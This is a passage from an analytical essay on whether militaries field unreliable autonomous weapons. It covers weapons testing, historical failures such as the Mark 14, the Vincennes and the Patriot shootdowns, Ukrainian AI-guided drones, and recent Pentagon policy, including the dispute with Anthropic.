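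Congress responded in the fiscal 2026 defense act by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job. But the next budget request cut the office's funding by about two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. The savings Hegseth promised in 2025 presumably explain much of the cut. The members of Congress who signed the Warren letter complained that, as of May 2026, the Pentagon had given them no analysis to justify the reorganization.

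They also objected that the office's annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July. POGO quotes the department as calling this a "proactive measure" for operational security, but found that the reports were still available at their old web addresses in mid-August. The published versions were already unclassified, although an enemy can still learn something from a list of weaknesses in American weapons. Without the reports, outsiders have few ways to check whether the Pentagon fields only weapons that work.

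The cuts are evidence against the fourth premise, because leaders who put reliability first would be unlikely to shrink the office that measures it. The cuts are weaker evidence of what military officers think, since a civilian secretary ordered them.

### The failures that testers notice

American military testing grew out of obvious failures. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter in a study of AI testing for the Air Force, traces the service's methods to a test center founded in 1951, partly to reduce an unacceptable rate of aircraft accidents. A crashed aircraft or a jammed rifle is hard to ignore, and investigators can usually find the cause. But nobody may notice when a program briefly classifies a fishing boat as a warship and then corrects itself.

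Testing therefore helps the skeptics most when a machine is obviously unreliable. An armed force with a working test system will probably reject or restrict a weapon that often attacks the wrong thing, as Pentagon leaders did with LOCAAS even after it had passed its tests. Testing offers much less protection against a weapon that fails once in 100,000 engagements, or only when it meets a particular opponent.

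Passing the tests could also make such a weapon more dangerous. Commanders who distrust a new machine restrict it closely, and they normally come to trust it after a long record without failures. After 300 successful trials, an officer would have good reason to trust the weapon against the targets in those trials, but might trust it just as much in a crisis that testers had never tried to reproduce.

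## When have militaries fielded weapons they did not fully understand?

Armed forces have often found a weapon's faults only after fielding it, as the Soviet Union did with its Oko satellites. Official inquiries and historians have documented several American cases well enough to show who knew what beforehand. A force may misunderstand the hardware, the way crews will use the automation, or the weapon's performance against a real enemy. Each problem needs a different remedy. More test firings will expose a bad fuse but reveal little about whether a crew trusts its screen too readily.

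### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was the main torpedo of American submarines when the United States entered the Second World War in December 1941. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo* explains that American designers wanted a torpedo that would explode beneath a ship's keel because warships had gained thicker armor and better side protection since the previous war. The Mark 6 exploder was supposed to sense the ship's magnetic field and set off the warhead at the right moment.

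The Navy tested this exploder only twice before the war, both times in 1926, according to the Naval Submarine League's *A New Perspective*. Even if both tests had succeeded, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 78 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The Navy also did little testing of the torpedo as a whole, and Hackaday's *The Mark 14 Torpedo* (2020) reports that those tests used a dummy warhead lighter than the real one. Torpedoes with real warheads ran about ten feet deeper than their crews had set them.

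Submarine captains noticed the problem first, but the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy office responsible for the torpedo, blamed them for using it badly. *The Great Torpedo Scandal*, from the Council of American Ambassadors, describes how an admiral in Australia ran his own depth tests, and the bureau objected that his test torpedoes were out of balance. He rebalanced them, repeated the tests and got the same result. The bureau gave way after Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the fleet, wrote to demand a correction.

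The Mark 14 torpedo had two other faults, which the depth error helped to hide. When a torpedo passed under a ship without exploding, a captain could not tell whether it had run too deep or the exploder had failed. The magnetic exploder was too sensitive. Captains who switched it off had to rely on a backup that fired on contact, and its firing pin often failed when the torpedo struck a ship. The same design had worked in earlier torpedoes, but the Mark 14 was faster and hit harder.

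According to the reference site NavWeaps, the Navy admitted the depth error in August 1942, ordered the magnetic exploder disabled in June 1943 and repaired the contact exploder in September 1943. The historian Clay Blair, quoted by Zimmerman (2013), wrote that men in the field found and fixed each of these faults "over the stubborn opposition of the Bureau of Ordnance".

Long before the June 1943 order, many captains left port with the magnetic exploder switched on, as required, and switched it off once they were out of sight of land. This is what the skeptics would expect of commanders. But the captains' distrust took about a year and a half of war to become Navy policy, because the office that controlled the design did not share it.

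### The Vincennes

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that links a powerful radar to computers, displays and missiles. The main official account is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and comments on it by Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

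The Navy understood the radar well, but it had hardly any experience of Aegis in battle and did not know how a crew would read the displays during a gunfight. That morning the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. One of its two guns had jammed, and at one point the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that it heeled over.

Most of the warnings the *Vincennes* crew had received were about the danger of firing too late. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate *Stark* with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The Navy then revised its rules of engagement to make clear that captains did not have to wait to be shot at before firing. Intelligence reports had warned of an attack around July 4, 1988, and Iranian F-14 fighters had recently been flying from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used.

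Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas and flew toward the ship. Captain Will Rogers had less than five minutes to decide how to respond. A crew member picked up an identification signal associated with Iranian F-14s. Crowe thought it might have come from another aircraft, because the operator had aimed his equipment at the airfield and had to move it by hand to follow the plane. Another crew member then reported that the plane was descending, as an attacker might, although it was climbing. Three others agreed with him, but the inquiry could not establish that they had reached that conclusion independently. Twenty to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, Rogers decided to fire.

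Aegis had recorded the flight correctly. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show a steady climb and a civilian identification code throughout. The crew of the *Sides*, a nearby frigate, judged the plane non-hostile seconds before the *Vincennes* fired.

Crowe doubted that the altitude mistake was decisive, because the aircraft was still flying straight at the ship, had come from a military airfield and had not answered repeated warnings. He also blamed Iran more than the crew. Crowe was not a neutral judge, since he had given the public a wrong account himself. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his first statement, that the plane was diving outside its usual air corridor, with Fogarty's finding that it was climbing inside it. Crowe's argument still has some force, because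 a program reading the radar data directly would not have mistaken a climb for a descent but might still have fired at the same silent, approaching aircraft.

The changes that followed concerned the operators and their displays. Crowe found that the captain and his main assistants had to look back and forth between displays for vital information, and he wanted the large screen to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. The Navy disciplined nobody. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Navy would modify the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

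### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based missile system that the US Army uses against aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorizes the shot, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that a contractor's engineer told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s defense against nuclear missiles. Safeguard would have operated at the edge of space during a nuclear war, when a mistaken shot would have mattered little, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft.

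The Army seems to have understood the difference at first. When it fielded Patriot in 1984, its guidance told crews not to use the automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi Scud missiles arrived too fast for semi-automatic operation, so crews had to use the automatic mode. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft but no shootdowns, and the Army ended the war confident in the automatic mode.

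Hawley warned against this in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the Army ignored him. It used less experienced crews and trained them less, although some later operational tests produced the kinds of errors he had described. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the Army's investigators told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened".

During a month of fighting in the 2003 Iraq war, the Patriot missile system engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and succeeded against at least eight. It also shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of Pentagon advisers, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties that month, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile. Patriot radars might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could bring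 one down. The equipment meant to identify friendly aircraft had already performed badly in exercises, and the board could not understand why nobody had fixed it.

The F-18 shootdown began with a safety measure adopted after the Tornado incident. Commanders wanted a second look before any launch, so crews put their launchers on standby but left the system in automatic mode. Then radar interference made it look as if a ballistic missile was coming in. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley says the officer only wanted the crews to prepare, but in automatic mode the system would fire as soon as a launcher was ready, and it did. There was no missile, and the interceptor's seeker found the F-18 instead.

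This is the closest real case to the frigate in the disputed strait. An officer with the authority to order a shot gave an order that was not meant to launch an interceptor, but the software's settings caused it to launch one. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not stopping the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

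The Air Force, which controls Patriot units in operations, responded by taking away their authority to fire, even in self-defense. That supports the skeptics. But a ballistic missile can arrive before a distant headquarters approves a shot, so the new rule effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened not to launch any more missiles. According to Hawley, similar restrictions were still in place in 2017. The Army also taught crews to question the system's classifications, but it did not lengthen their training much, and Hawley reported that the same kinds of errors still occurred in operational tests.

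The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more control. Hawley is less hopeful about this because people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right and then taking over within seconds. In his view, a system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its formal mode. He found that the requirement for "positive human control" could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". He accepts automation because a large missile attack would overwhelm people, but he wants crews to learn from experience when to trust it. He also wants designers to test systems with expert users early, because by the final tests it is usually too late to change much. Americans for Responsible Innovation likewise argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is fielded.

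Outsiders cannot easily judge how much has changed since. *Missile Defense System*, a chapter of the fiscal 2025 report by the test office DOT&E, notes that the office itself has no access to the Army's data for assessing Patriot's performance.

### Interceptors in the ground before the tests

The Ground-based Midcourse Defense system is meant to protect the United States from long-range missiles, using interceptors kept in silos in Alaska and California. Each interceptor carries a "kill vehicle" designed to find an enemy warhead in space and destroy it by collision. In December 2002, President George W. Bush ordered the Pentagon to begin fielding the system by 2004. The order came six days after a failed test, according to Arms Control Today's *Missile Defense Fails Test; System Remains Grounded*, which put the system's record at five hits in eight scripted attempts.

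The main unknown was whether the system would work against a real attack. In August 2000 the Pentagon's test office judged that the results justified more development but not deployment, and it made 50 recommendations for better testing. GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004), published seven months before the deadline, found that no part of the system had been flight-tested in the form the Pentagon was about to deploy. In tests up to then, the target had carried a transponder that helped the defense track it. The Missile Defense Agency, which ran the program, had no plans for unrehearsed tests, or for operational testing before the system went into service. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Technical Realities* (2004) argued that the system would have no demonstrated defensive capability.

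Supporters thought that some defense was better than none. In the U.S. Army's *GMD arrives in Fort Greely*, the program's director, Major General John Holly, calls the limited system "a vast improvement" over a defense that was "nonexistent". The argument is reasonable as long as nobody relies on the system more than its tests justify.

The first interceptor went into its silo in July 2004. Accounts differ on whether Bush then declared the system operational. Alaska National Guard (2014), a tenth-anniversary notice, states that he did so on September 30, 2004. But Arms Control Today reported soon after the end of that year that he had missed his goal of doing so, and Carnegie Endowment (2005) still found no sign of a declaration the following October. The reports from the time seem more reliable. In December 2004, the Pentagon attempted the first flight of the interceptor model already in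 the silos, but the interceptor shut itself down before launch.

The delay gives the skeptics some support. Arms Control Today's *Missile Defense Still on Hold* mentioned reports that military commands, particularly Strategic Command, lacked confidence in the system. Those commands had to advise the defense secretary on whether to put it on alert. So the officers who would have to use the weapon apparently held back even though the president was in a hurry. But the interceptors were already in the ground, and a Strategic Command spokesman said the system gave some protection whatever its official status. The country would probably have used them in an emergency.

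GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2006) concluded that the rush had led the agency to design, test and build the system all at once. The agency's own audits found unclear design requirements and interceptors of uncertain reliability. The agency then put quality inspectors in contractors' factories and planned more realistic tests. The U.S. Air Force's *Operational missile defense test a total success* reported that ordinary crews hit a mock warhead in space. But the first test with a salvo of interceptors, in March 2019, came 13 years late, according to a GAO finding reported by the trade publication Inside Defense.

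Scientific American's *We Can’t Count on Missile Defense to Defeat Incoming Nukes* found no basis in the 19 tests conducted by then for expecting an interceptor to work more than about half the time. It criticized President Donald Trump for claiming that two interceptors would be enough to stop a missile. If each works half the time and they fail independently, two interceptors stop a missile 75 percent of the time and four stop it 94 percent of the time. With four interceptors for each of ten missiles, the chance of stopping all ten is about 52 percent. A design fault common to all the interceptors would lower these odds.

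Experts still disagree about how well the system works. DOT&E says it has shown it can stop a small number of missiles with simple countermeasures, while the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) finds that no system has been shown to work against realistic long-range threats. They seem to differ mainly over what counts as realistic, since DOT&E also complains that tests include too few realistic decoys and large attacks.

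People decide whether to launch these interceptors, but overconfidence in them could still help start a war. The physicists note that some people may value a limited defense because it would make a preemptive attack on an enemy easier. A president who believed the interceptors would stop North Korea's retaliation might strike first, and the untested system would have influenced that choice even though no one had delegated any authority to it.

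### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. Their parts interact in ways nobody foresaw and are so tightly connected that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. Hawley describes the Patriot shootdowns as normal accidents in this sense. The loss of the F-18 fits especially well because it required a false radar track, launchers on standby, an ambiguous order and a seeker that locked on to the wrong object, none of which would have destroyed the aircraft by itself.

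Scott Sagan, who studied the false nuclear alarms, extended the theory to nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He added that safety measures can create new ways to fail, as the standby rule did in Iraq. He also thought that organizations learn badly from accidents because they prefer to blame operators and keep failures secret, and the Bureau of Ordnance fits this pattern closely.

Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and their colleagues instead studied dangerous organizations that seldom have serious accidents, such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later popularized the term "high-reliability organizations" for them. People in these organizations treat small errors as warnings, train constantly and stay suspicious of success. Hawley uses this standard too, and judged that Patriot units did not meet it in 2003 and still did not in 2017.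 He evidently believes that some accidents will happen anyway, but that better crews would have fewer.

The two schools disagree more sharply about whether good organization can make up for a dangerous design. Perrow thought that a tightly connected system needs strict central control, that an unpredictable one needs people on the spot free to improvise, and that no organization can fully provide both. The Air Force's decision about Patriot illustrates the problem, since central control protected friendly aircraft but was too slow to stop missiles. High-reliability researchers would answer that an aircraft carrier has a strict hierarchy but still lets a junior sailor halt a landing.

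But a carrier's crew lands aircraft every day and learns of its mistakes at once. The crew of a defensive system has almost no experience of a crisis that could lead to war, and may never find out how often it came close to disaster. Perrow and Sagan therefore seem to have the better argument about the risk of a flash war. But their theory does not explain the Mark 14's faults, which were ordinary defects that a few dozen realistic firings would probably have revealed. The theory is also difficult to disprove, because its defenders can always attribute a long safe period to luck.

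### Who decided?

| Case | What people had delegated | Could that act escalate a conflict? | Who or what decided in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 | When to detonate, after a captain had fired | Hardly: the countries were already at war, and the torpedo often did not explode | The captain chose to attack; the exploder often settled whether the attack worked |
| *Vincennes* | Tracking, but not identifying or firing | Not the tracking alone, but the captain's shot could | The captain, on the basis of his crew's mistaken reports |
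| Patriot and the F-18 | Firing at apparent ballistic missiles once a launcher was ready | Yes, if it hit an aircraft from a country outside the war | The software, after an order that the officer had not meant as permission to fire |
| Ground-based interceptors | Finding and hitting the warhead, after people had ordered a launch | Yes, if they hit another power's rocket or made a leader overconfident | Nobody yet, because no one has used them in combat |

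Skeptics can point out that none of these systems had the authority to start a war, that none started one, and that the services generally responded to failures by restricting or correcting the weapon. The Air Force, for example, took away Patriot's firing authority altogether.

Critics can answer that people had formal control in every case and it did not prevent the errors. On the *Vincennes*, Captain Rogers had accurate sensors and made the decision that skeptics want a human to make, and he shot down an airliner. The shootdown could have badly escalated the conflict. Iran instead accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution with Iraq about two weeks later, but Rogers could not have counted on that.

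The critics' answer is a weaker argument against delegation itself, because the *Vincennes* case shows human error rather than a machine taking over. The Patriot case supports them better. The Army was cautious about the automatic mode in 1984, relaxed after one successful war and became cautious again only after three deaths. Restrictions imposed after a failure are useful if the force survives and has time to learn from it. The Navy had 21 months to fix its torpedoes, but a flash war would leave no time for such fixes.

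### Why the cases give no failure rate

These cases are well known because they went wrong, so they cannot show how often armed forces misunderstand their weapons. A cruiser that correctly lets an airliner pass does not prompt an investigation. The Navy never used the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in combat, so there is no comparable record of its success or failure.

Even with a complete list of errors, the error rate depends on what they are counted against. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, which was 2 of its 11 engagements, or 18 percent. It was also about one for every 20,000 coalition sorties, and probably no more than one for every million times a Patriot radar observed a friendly aircraft. An officer deciding whether to believe a particular alarm has reason to worry about the 18 percent, while a pilot planning a flight may find the rate per sortie somewhat reassuring.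 Estimating the risk of a flash war would require counting the crises in which rival automated weapons faced each other with permission to fire, and there have been too few of those, if any, to calculate a rate.

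## Does the urgency of war override testing and review?

Spending six more months testing a weapon mostly loses a military time and money in peacetime, but in wartime it also loses soldiers the weapon might have saved. If the skeptics' fourth premise is right that militaries refuse to field weapons they cannot rely on, they must sometimes refuse even when their own soldiers are dying for lack of those weapons.

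A simple inequality describes the choice. Suppose further tests would take *t* months, and the weapon would save *L* lives in each of those months. Let *f* be the chance that the tests catch a fault that would otherwise cause a disaster, and *C* the number of people the disaster would kill. Counting only lives, waiting pays if

*f* × *C* > *L* × *t*.

In peacetime *L*, the number of lives lost per month of delay, is close to zero, so almost any useful test is worth running. In wartime, suppose that *L* is 20 and that six months of tests have a 1 percent chance of catching a disastrous fault. Waiting would lose 120 lives, so the tests would be justified only if the disaster would kill more than 12,000 people. A friendly-fire accident would kill far fewer than that, but a war with a new enemy could kill many times more. Urgency is therefore a good reason to field a weapon that might hit the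 wrong vehicle, but not one that might start a war.

Commanders will probably lean toward speed even when the inequality favors waiting, because the 120 deaths from waiting are easier to see than a 1 percent chance of disaster. An officer who skips the tests will also avoid the disaster 99 times in 100, which makes the decision look wise.

The enemy's adaptation adds to the pressure. *Ukraine's Drone War Is Changing Every Few Months*, from the Ukrainian government outlet UNITED24 Media, reports the military's warning that it must innovate faster to survive. Six months of testing is hard to justify if the enemy finds a countermeasure in four.

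### Buying in a hurry

The United States has a separate process for urgent purchases. A commander in the field reports that troops lack something and that without it people may die or a mission may fail. The Joint Staff checks the request, and officials look for a product that a company can deliver ideally within months and at most in about two years. They may order it in quantity while engineers are still testing it.

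A 2002 law, which Congress later widened, lets the defense secretary waive many buying and testing rules for urgently needed equipment. Under the original law, testers still had to assess the equipment and tell the troops about its faults, but a fault could not be the deciding factor in whether to deploy it. An autonomous weapon bought this way would also need the senior reviews in Directive 3000.09, unless the deputy secretary waived them for urgent military need.

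The war in Iraq showed that delay can be deadly. In February 2005, Marine commanders there asked for about 1,200 vehicles designed to survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon did not make them its top purchasing priority until May 2007, and bombs killed hundreds of Americans in the meantime. It then bought thousands while testing continued. Some rolled over too easily, and soldiers died as a result, though surely far fewer than the vehicles saved.

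In 2005 the Army also rushed the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that warships use against missiles, to bases in Iraq to shoot down rockets and mortar rounds. Despite the hurry, the Army kept this highly automated weapon at fixed bases and loaded it with shells that self-destruct in the air, so that they would not land on the people below.

### What the software does in Ukraine

Ukraine is fighting a larger country, is short of soldiers, and faces jamming that cuts the radio links between drones and their pilots. Danylo Tsvok, who heads the Defense Ministry's AI center, called AI a matter of "our survival" in the Associated Press article *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*.

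Most of the autonomy in use is a response to jamming. *Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, 2026), a study for the French research institute Ifri, describes a small computer with a camera that is added alongside a drone's ordinary controls. The pilot flies the drone toward a target, locks on to it and hands over control. The computer then steers for the last few hundred meters, where terrain or jamming often cuts the link to the pilot. Simple versions follow a patch of contrast in the camera image. Better ones recognize types of object, which helps them keep tracking a vehicle among trees or wreckage.

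Drone pilots are making their last decision farther from the target. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* found that the range at which software could recognize a target had grown from 300 meters to an average of one kilometer in combat, and two in ideal conditions. At 60 miles an hour, a drone covers 300 meters in about 11 seconds and two kilometers in about 75. If the drone has lost its link to the pilot, nobody can call off the attack if a soldier raises his hands or an ambulance pulls up during that time.

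Drones with AI targeting spread quickly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* found that neither Russia nor Ukraine was using AI drones at scale in early June 2025. The military newsletter Trench Art dates the large-scale use of AI targeting to 2025 for short-range drones and 2026 for mid-range ones. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, judged in July that Russian jamming had not kept up.

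Some longer-range drones take over from the operator earlier. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) cites the Defense Ministry as saying that an operator flies the drone to a designated grid square, where onboard systems take over navigation and targeting. This is the same handover with the software in control for longer if the operator has already chosen the building or vehicle, but if the operator has chosen only the square, the software chooses what to destroy.

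Most observers think Ukraine does not yet have fully autonomous weapons. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reached that conclusion after more than a dozen interviews. In *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article for a Norwegian engineering magazine, Valle (2026) reported that pilots still flew the drones manually to the target, and that full autonomy might be technically possible but was hardly desirable for the military.

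Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes one reported exception, a test near Bakhmut around mid-2024 claimed by the Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy. Ten drones supposedly cut their radio links, switched to a "Terminator mode" and attacked whatever they found. In UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*, he says people flying other drones later found that the attack had hit a couple of soldiers and a truck. But the attacking drones sent back no video, so something else may have killed the men, and Ukraine has not confirmed the test.

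| Use | What a person settles | What the software settles | How common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance in the last stretch | The target | The path to it | Widespread |
| Mid-range drones sent to a grid square | The square, and perhaps the target | The final approach, and perhaps the target | Growing in 2026 |
| Small groups of drones | The objective | Routes, roles and timing | Limited |
| "Terminator mode" | The area | Whom and what to attack | One unconfirmed test |

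Ukraine's rules are unclear. UNITED24 Media reports that the Defense Ministry forbids fully autonomous operation and requires a person to verify the target. This fits Ukraine's practice better than Small Wars Journal's description of a ban on AI in the final stage of interception, which cannot be literally right because Ukraine uses AI most in that stage. The country has no official policy on autonomous weapons, and the rule may loosen. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI controlled terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* reports that the government was discussing more flexible rules with defense companies.

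### Testing at the front

Ukraine tests its machines before buying them in bulk. According to CSIS, the authorities approve guidance modules as separate components, so the army can buy a module that works on several kinds of drone. In 2024 it began buying 10,000 drones with AI, about half a percent of the nearly two million that Ukraine built that year. War Room (2025) reports trials of more than 70 ground robots for reliability, readiness, and performance under jamming and far from their controllers. Elite units were already using several of these robots before the trials.

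The larger test takes place at the front. Developers train small models on small data sets, watch how they perform, and retrain them as the enemy changes its camouflage and tactics. One advantage over any peacetime range is the number of trials. If a fault never appeared in 10,000 independent flights, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate would be about 0.03 percent, and few American test programs could afford that many trials.

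The bound is valid only if somebody would notice the fault. Small Wars Journal points out that a drone without a radio link may leave no video and no operator's log. The records can therefore look the same whether the drone destroyed a civilian van or was brought down by jamming. This makes combat a much better measure of how often drones hit something than of how often they hit the wrong thing.

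CSIS found that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent, and that units often needed one or two drones for a target instead of eight or nine. About 20 to 30 percent of strikes therefore still fail, and "success" can mean landing within a reasonable radius instead of hitting an exact point. The drones have trouble with bad weather, camouflage and fast targets. A pilot whose brigade tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with a vehicle driving over rough ground. There appears to be no comparable public figure for how often these drones attack the wrong target.

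An army that loses four out of five drones to jamming will reasonably accept a module that cuts the loss to one in four, even though no peacetime tester would call that reliable. The fourth premise therefore holds in a weaker form, which is that armies at war want weapons that work better than what they have now.

### What is left for the operator

CSIS reported that people still made the engagement decisions and could override the software. It also found that a soldier could learn to use the autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. Such short training lets many more people use them, but Hawley's experience with Patriot suggests a risk, since he found that poorly trained crews made a system automatic in practice.

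Because soldiers are scarce, each operator also has to divide their attention among more drones. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a Ukrainian unit that relies on a single operator for a whole raid. Kostiuk and colleagues found units using one company's software to fly three to eight drones at a time. If eight drones reached their targets within the same minute, one person would have seven and a half seconds to check each target, compared with the four seconds the frigate's duty officer had for a dozen.

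Andrew Hoskins, a University of Edinburgh professor who studies AI and war, told UNITED24 Media that the human in the loop is "a nonsensical argument" because operators face systematic pressure to defer to the machine. This seems overstated for a pilot who has just flown a drone to a tank and can see it on a screen. It fits better when software scans thousands of hours of footage and gives a tired officer a list. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs Machine* makes a similar argument about Ukraine's command software, which has cut the time between spotting a target and firing from days to minutes.

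Urgency doesn't always favor autonomy. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that drones trailing a fiber-optic cable make up 70 percent of those Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. The cable leaves no radio signal to jam, so the pilot keeps control until impact. In December 2024, Ukrainian forces also attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered all of the robots remotely. In both cases, an army under extreme pressure protected its soldiers and its control links while people still chose the targets. The cable kept pilots in control because it worked better for many jobs, rather than because of a principle about autonomy.

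Evidence about Russian practice comes largely from Ukrainian reports. According to Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine*, the first confirmed combat use of a Shahed with a camera, an AI module and a radio link was on June 19, 2025. The Shahed is a long-range attack drone of Iranian design. That October, Ukrainian forces near Pokrovsk intercepted a V2U, a drone that Frontliner says selects its own targets. In 2026 Russia introduced the Geran-4, which Frontliner describes similarly.

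If these descriptions are right, Russia has gone further than anything Ukraine officially fields. But it is easier to tell from a drone's electronics what it can do than what its users allow it to do. McAuliffe (2026), in *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*, still described both countries' deployed drones as semi-autonomous, but expected hundreds or thousands of fully autonomous ones within a few years.

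### The American push for speed

Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary of defense, announced the Replicator program in August 2023, when the United States was not at war with a major power. The program was urgent because planners feared a war with China. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) described a plan to field thousands of cheap, expendable, AI-enabled vehicles by 2026. Officials insisted that people would always be in control, but experts expected speed and swarms to reduce people to supervisors.

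By its deadline in August 2025, the program had reportedly delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands, partly because some were unreliable and others too expensive or too slow to build. Poor reliability did hold the machines back, as the skeptics would expect, but mostly through technical failures rather than officers' reluctance.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026, the "speed wins" memorandum, aimed to give the military new commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release. It listed testing and certification among the possible obstacles and set up a way to waive requirements not set by statute. One project would develop AI agents to help manage battles, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The memorandum treated *L* × *t* as the larger side of the inequality before anyone had estimated *f* or *C* for a particular system.

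The strategy also told officials to write permission for any lawful use into AI contracts, a demand that was already causing a dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) gives the background. Claude reportedly played a part in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. When Anthropic asked how the military was using its models, officials worried that the company might try to block some uses and asked AI companies to allow "all lawful purposes".

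Anthropic was willing to adapt its terms but refused two uses, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense, but that current frontier models are "simply not reliable enough" to run them. The Pentagon held that the law and its own policies should limit what it does, and that a supplier should not be able to restrict a lawful operation. A spokesman said the department did not want to use AI for weapons that operate without human involvement.

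On February 27, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply chain risk. Anthropic sued. A district court granted the company a preliminary injunction on March 26, but on April 8 an appeals court denied its request for a stay.

The dispute reverses the roles in the fourth premise. The manufacturer said its product was too unreliable for use in a weapon, and the armed force objected to that limit. But a military can want to make that decision itself without wanting to field something unreliable. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. So the dispute is better evidence about who gets to set limits than about what the military would do without them.

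In the fall Hegseth applied the same reasoning to weapons that bring down drones. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* that a directive of September 28, published on October 2, told officials to treat delays in approving counter-drone requests as operational risks. The directive also targeted slow safety reviews and ordered a single approval process that would clear validated systems to run on military networks in days or weeks instead of months. A corrected version followed on November 5. Officials must record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force in charge, according to Vincent (2026) in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*.

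This puts the risks of waiting on record, so peacetime officials can see them almost as clearly as wartime commanders do. The task force also collects hazard assessments, which keep the risks of acting on record too, but the new reporting duty falls on people who delay or refuse, so an official who doubts a system's safety now has a reason to keep quiet. This hardly affects the risk of war when the system is a jammer guarding an airfield in Texas, but it would matter more for a weapon on a base near a rival's border, where the drone overhead may belong to another government.

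Speed would be the purpose of Autonomous Warfare Command. When Hegseth announced it on September 30, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it" (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). Vincent reports that the Pentagon wants to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, before the command begins operating that October. Creating a new combatant command requires a law, but according to the planners' memo, the secretary can "delegate available authorities as necessary" without one. The command would build up uncrewed systems, but its mission does not include deciding when to use them against another country.

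The Iran war, which began on February 28, 2026, shows how speed affects the people who approve targets. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Palantir's Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. One strike hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children, but the cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, while Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had released no findings by November 26. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, but Amodei said in June that a person makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played. In *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026),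 Oliverio reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions. They may well be right, but the Minab strike cannot be used as proof until the findings are public.

### Authority to strike or authority to escalate?

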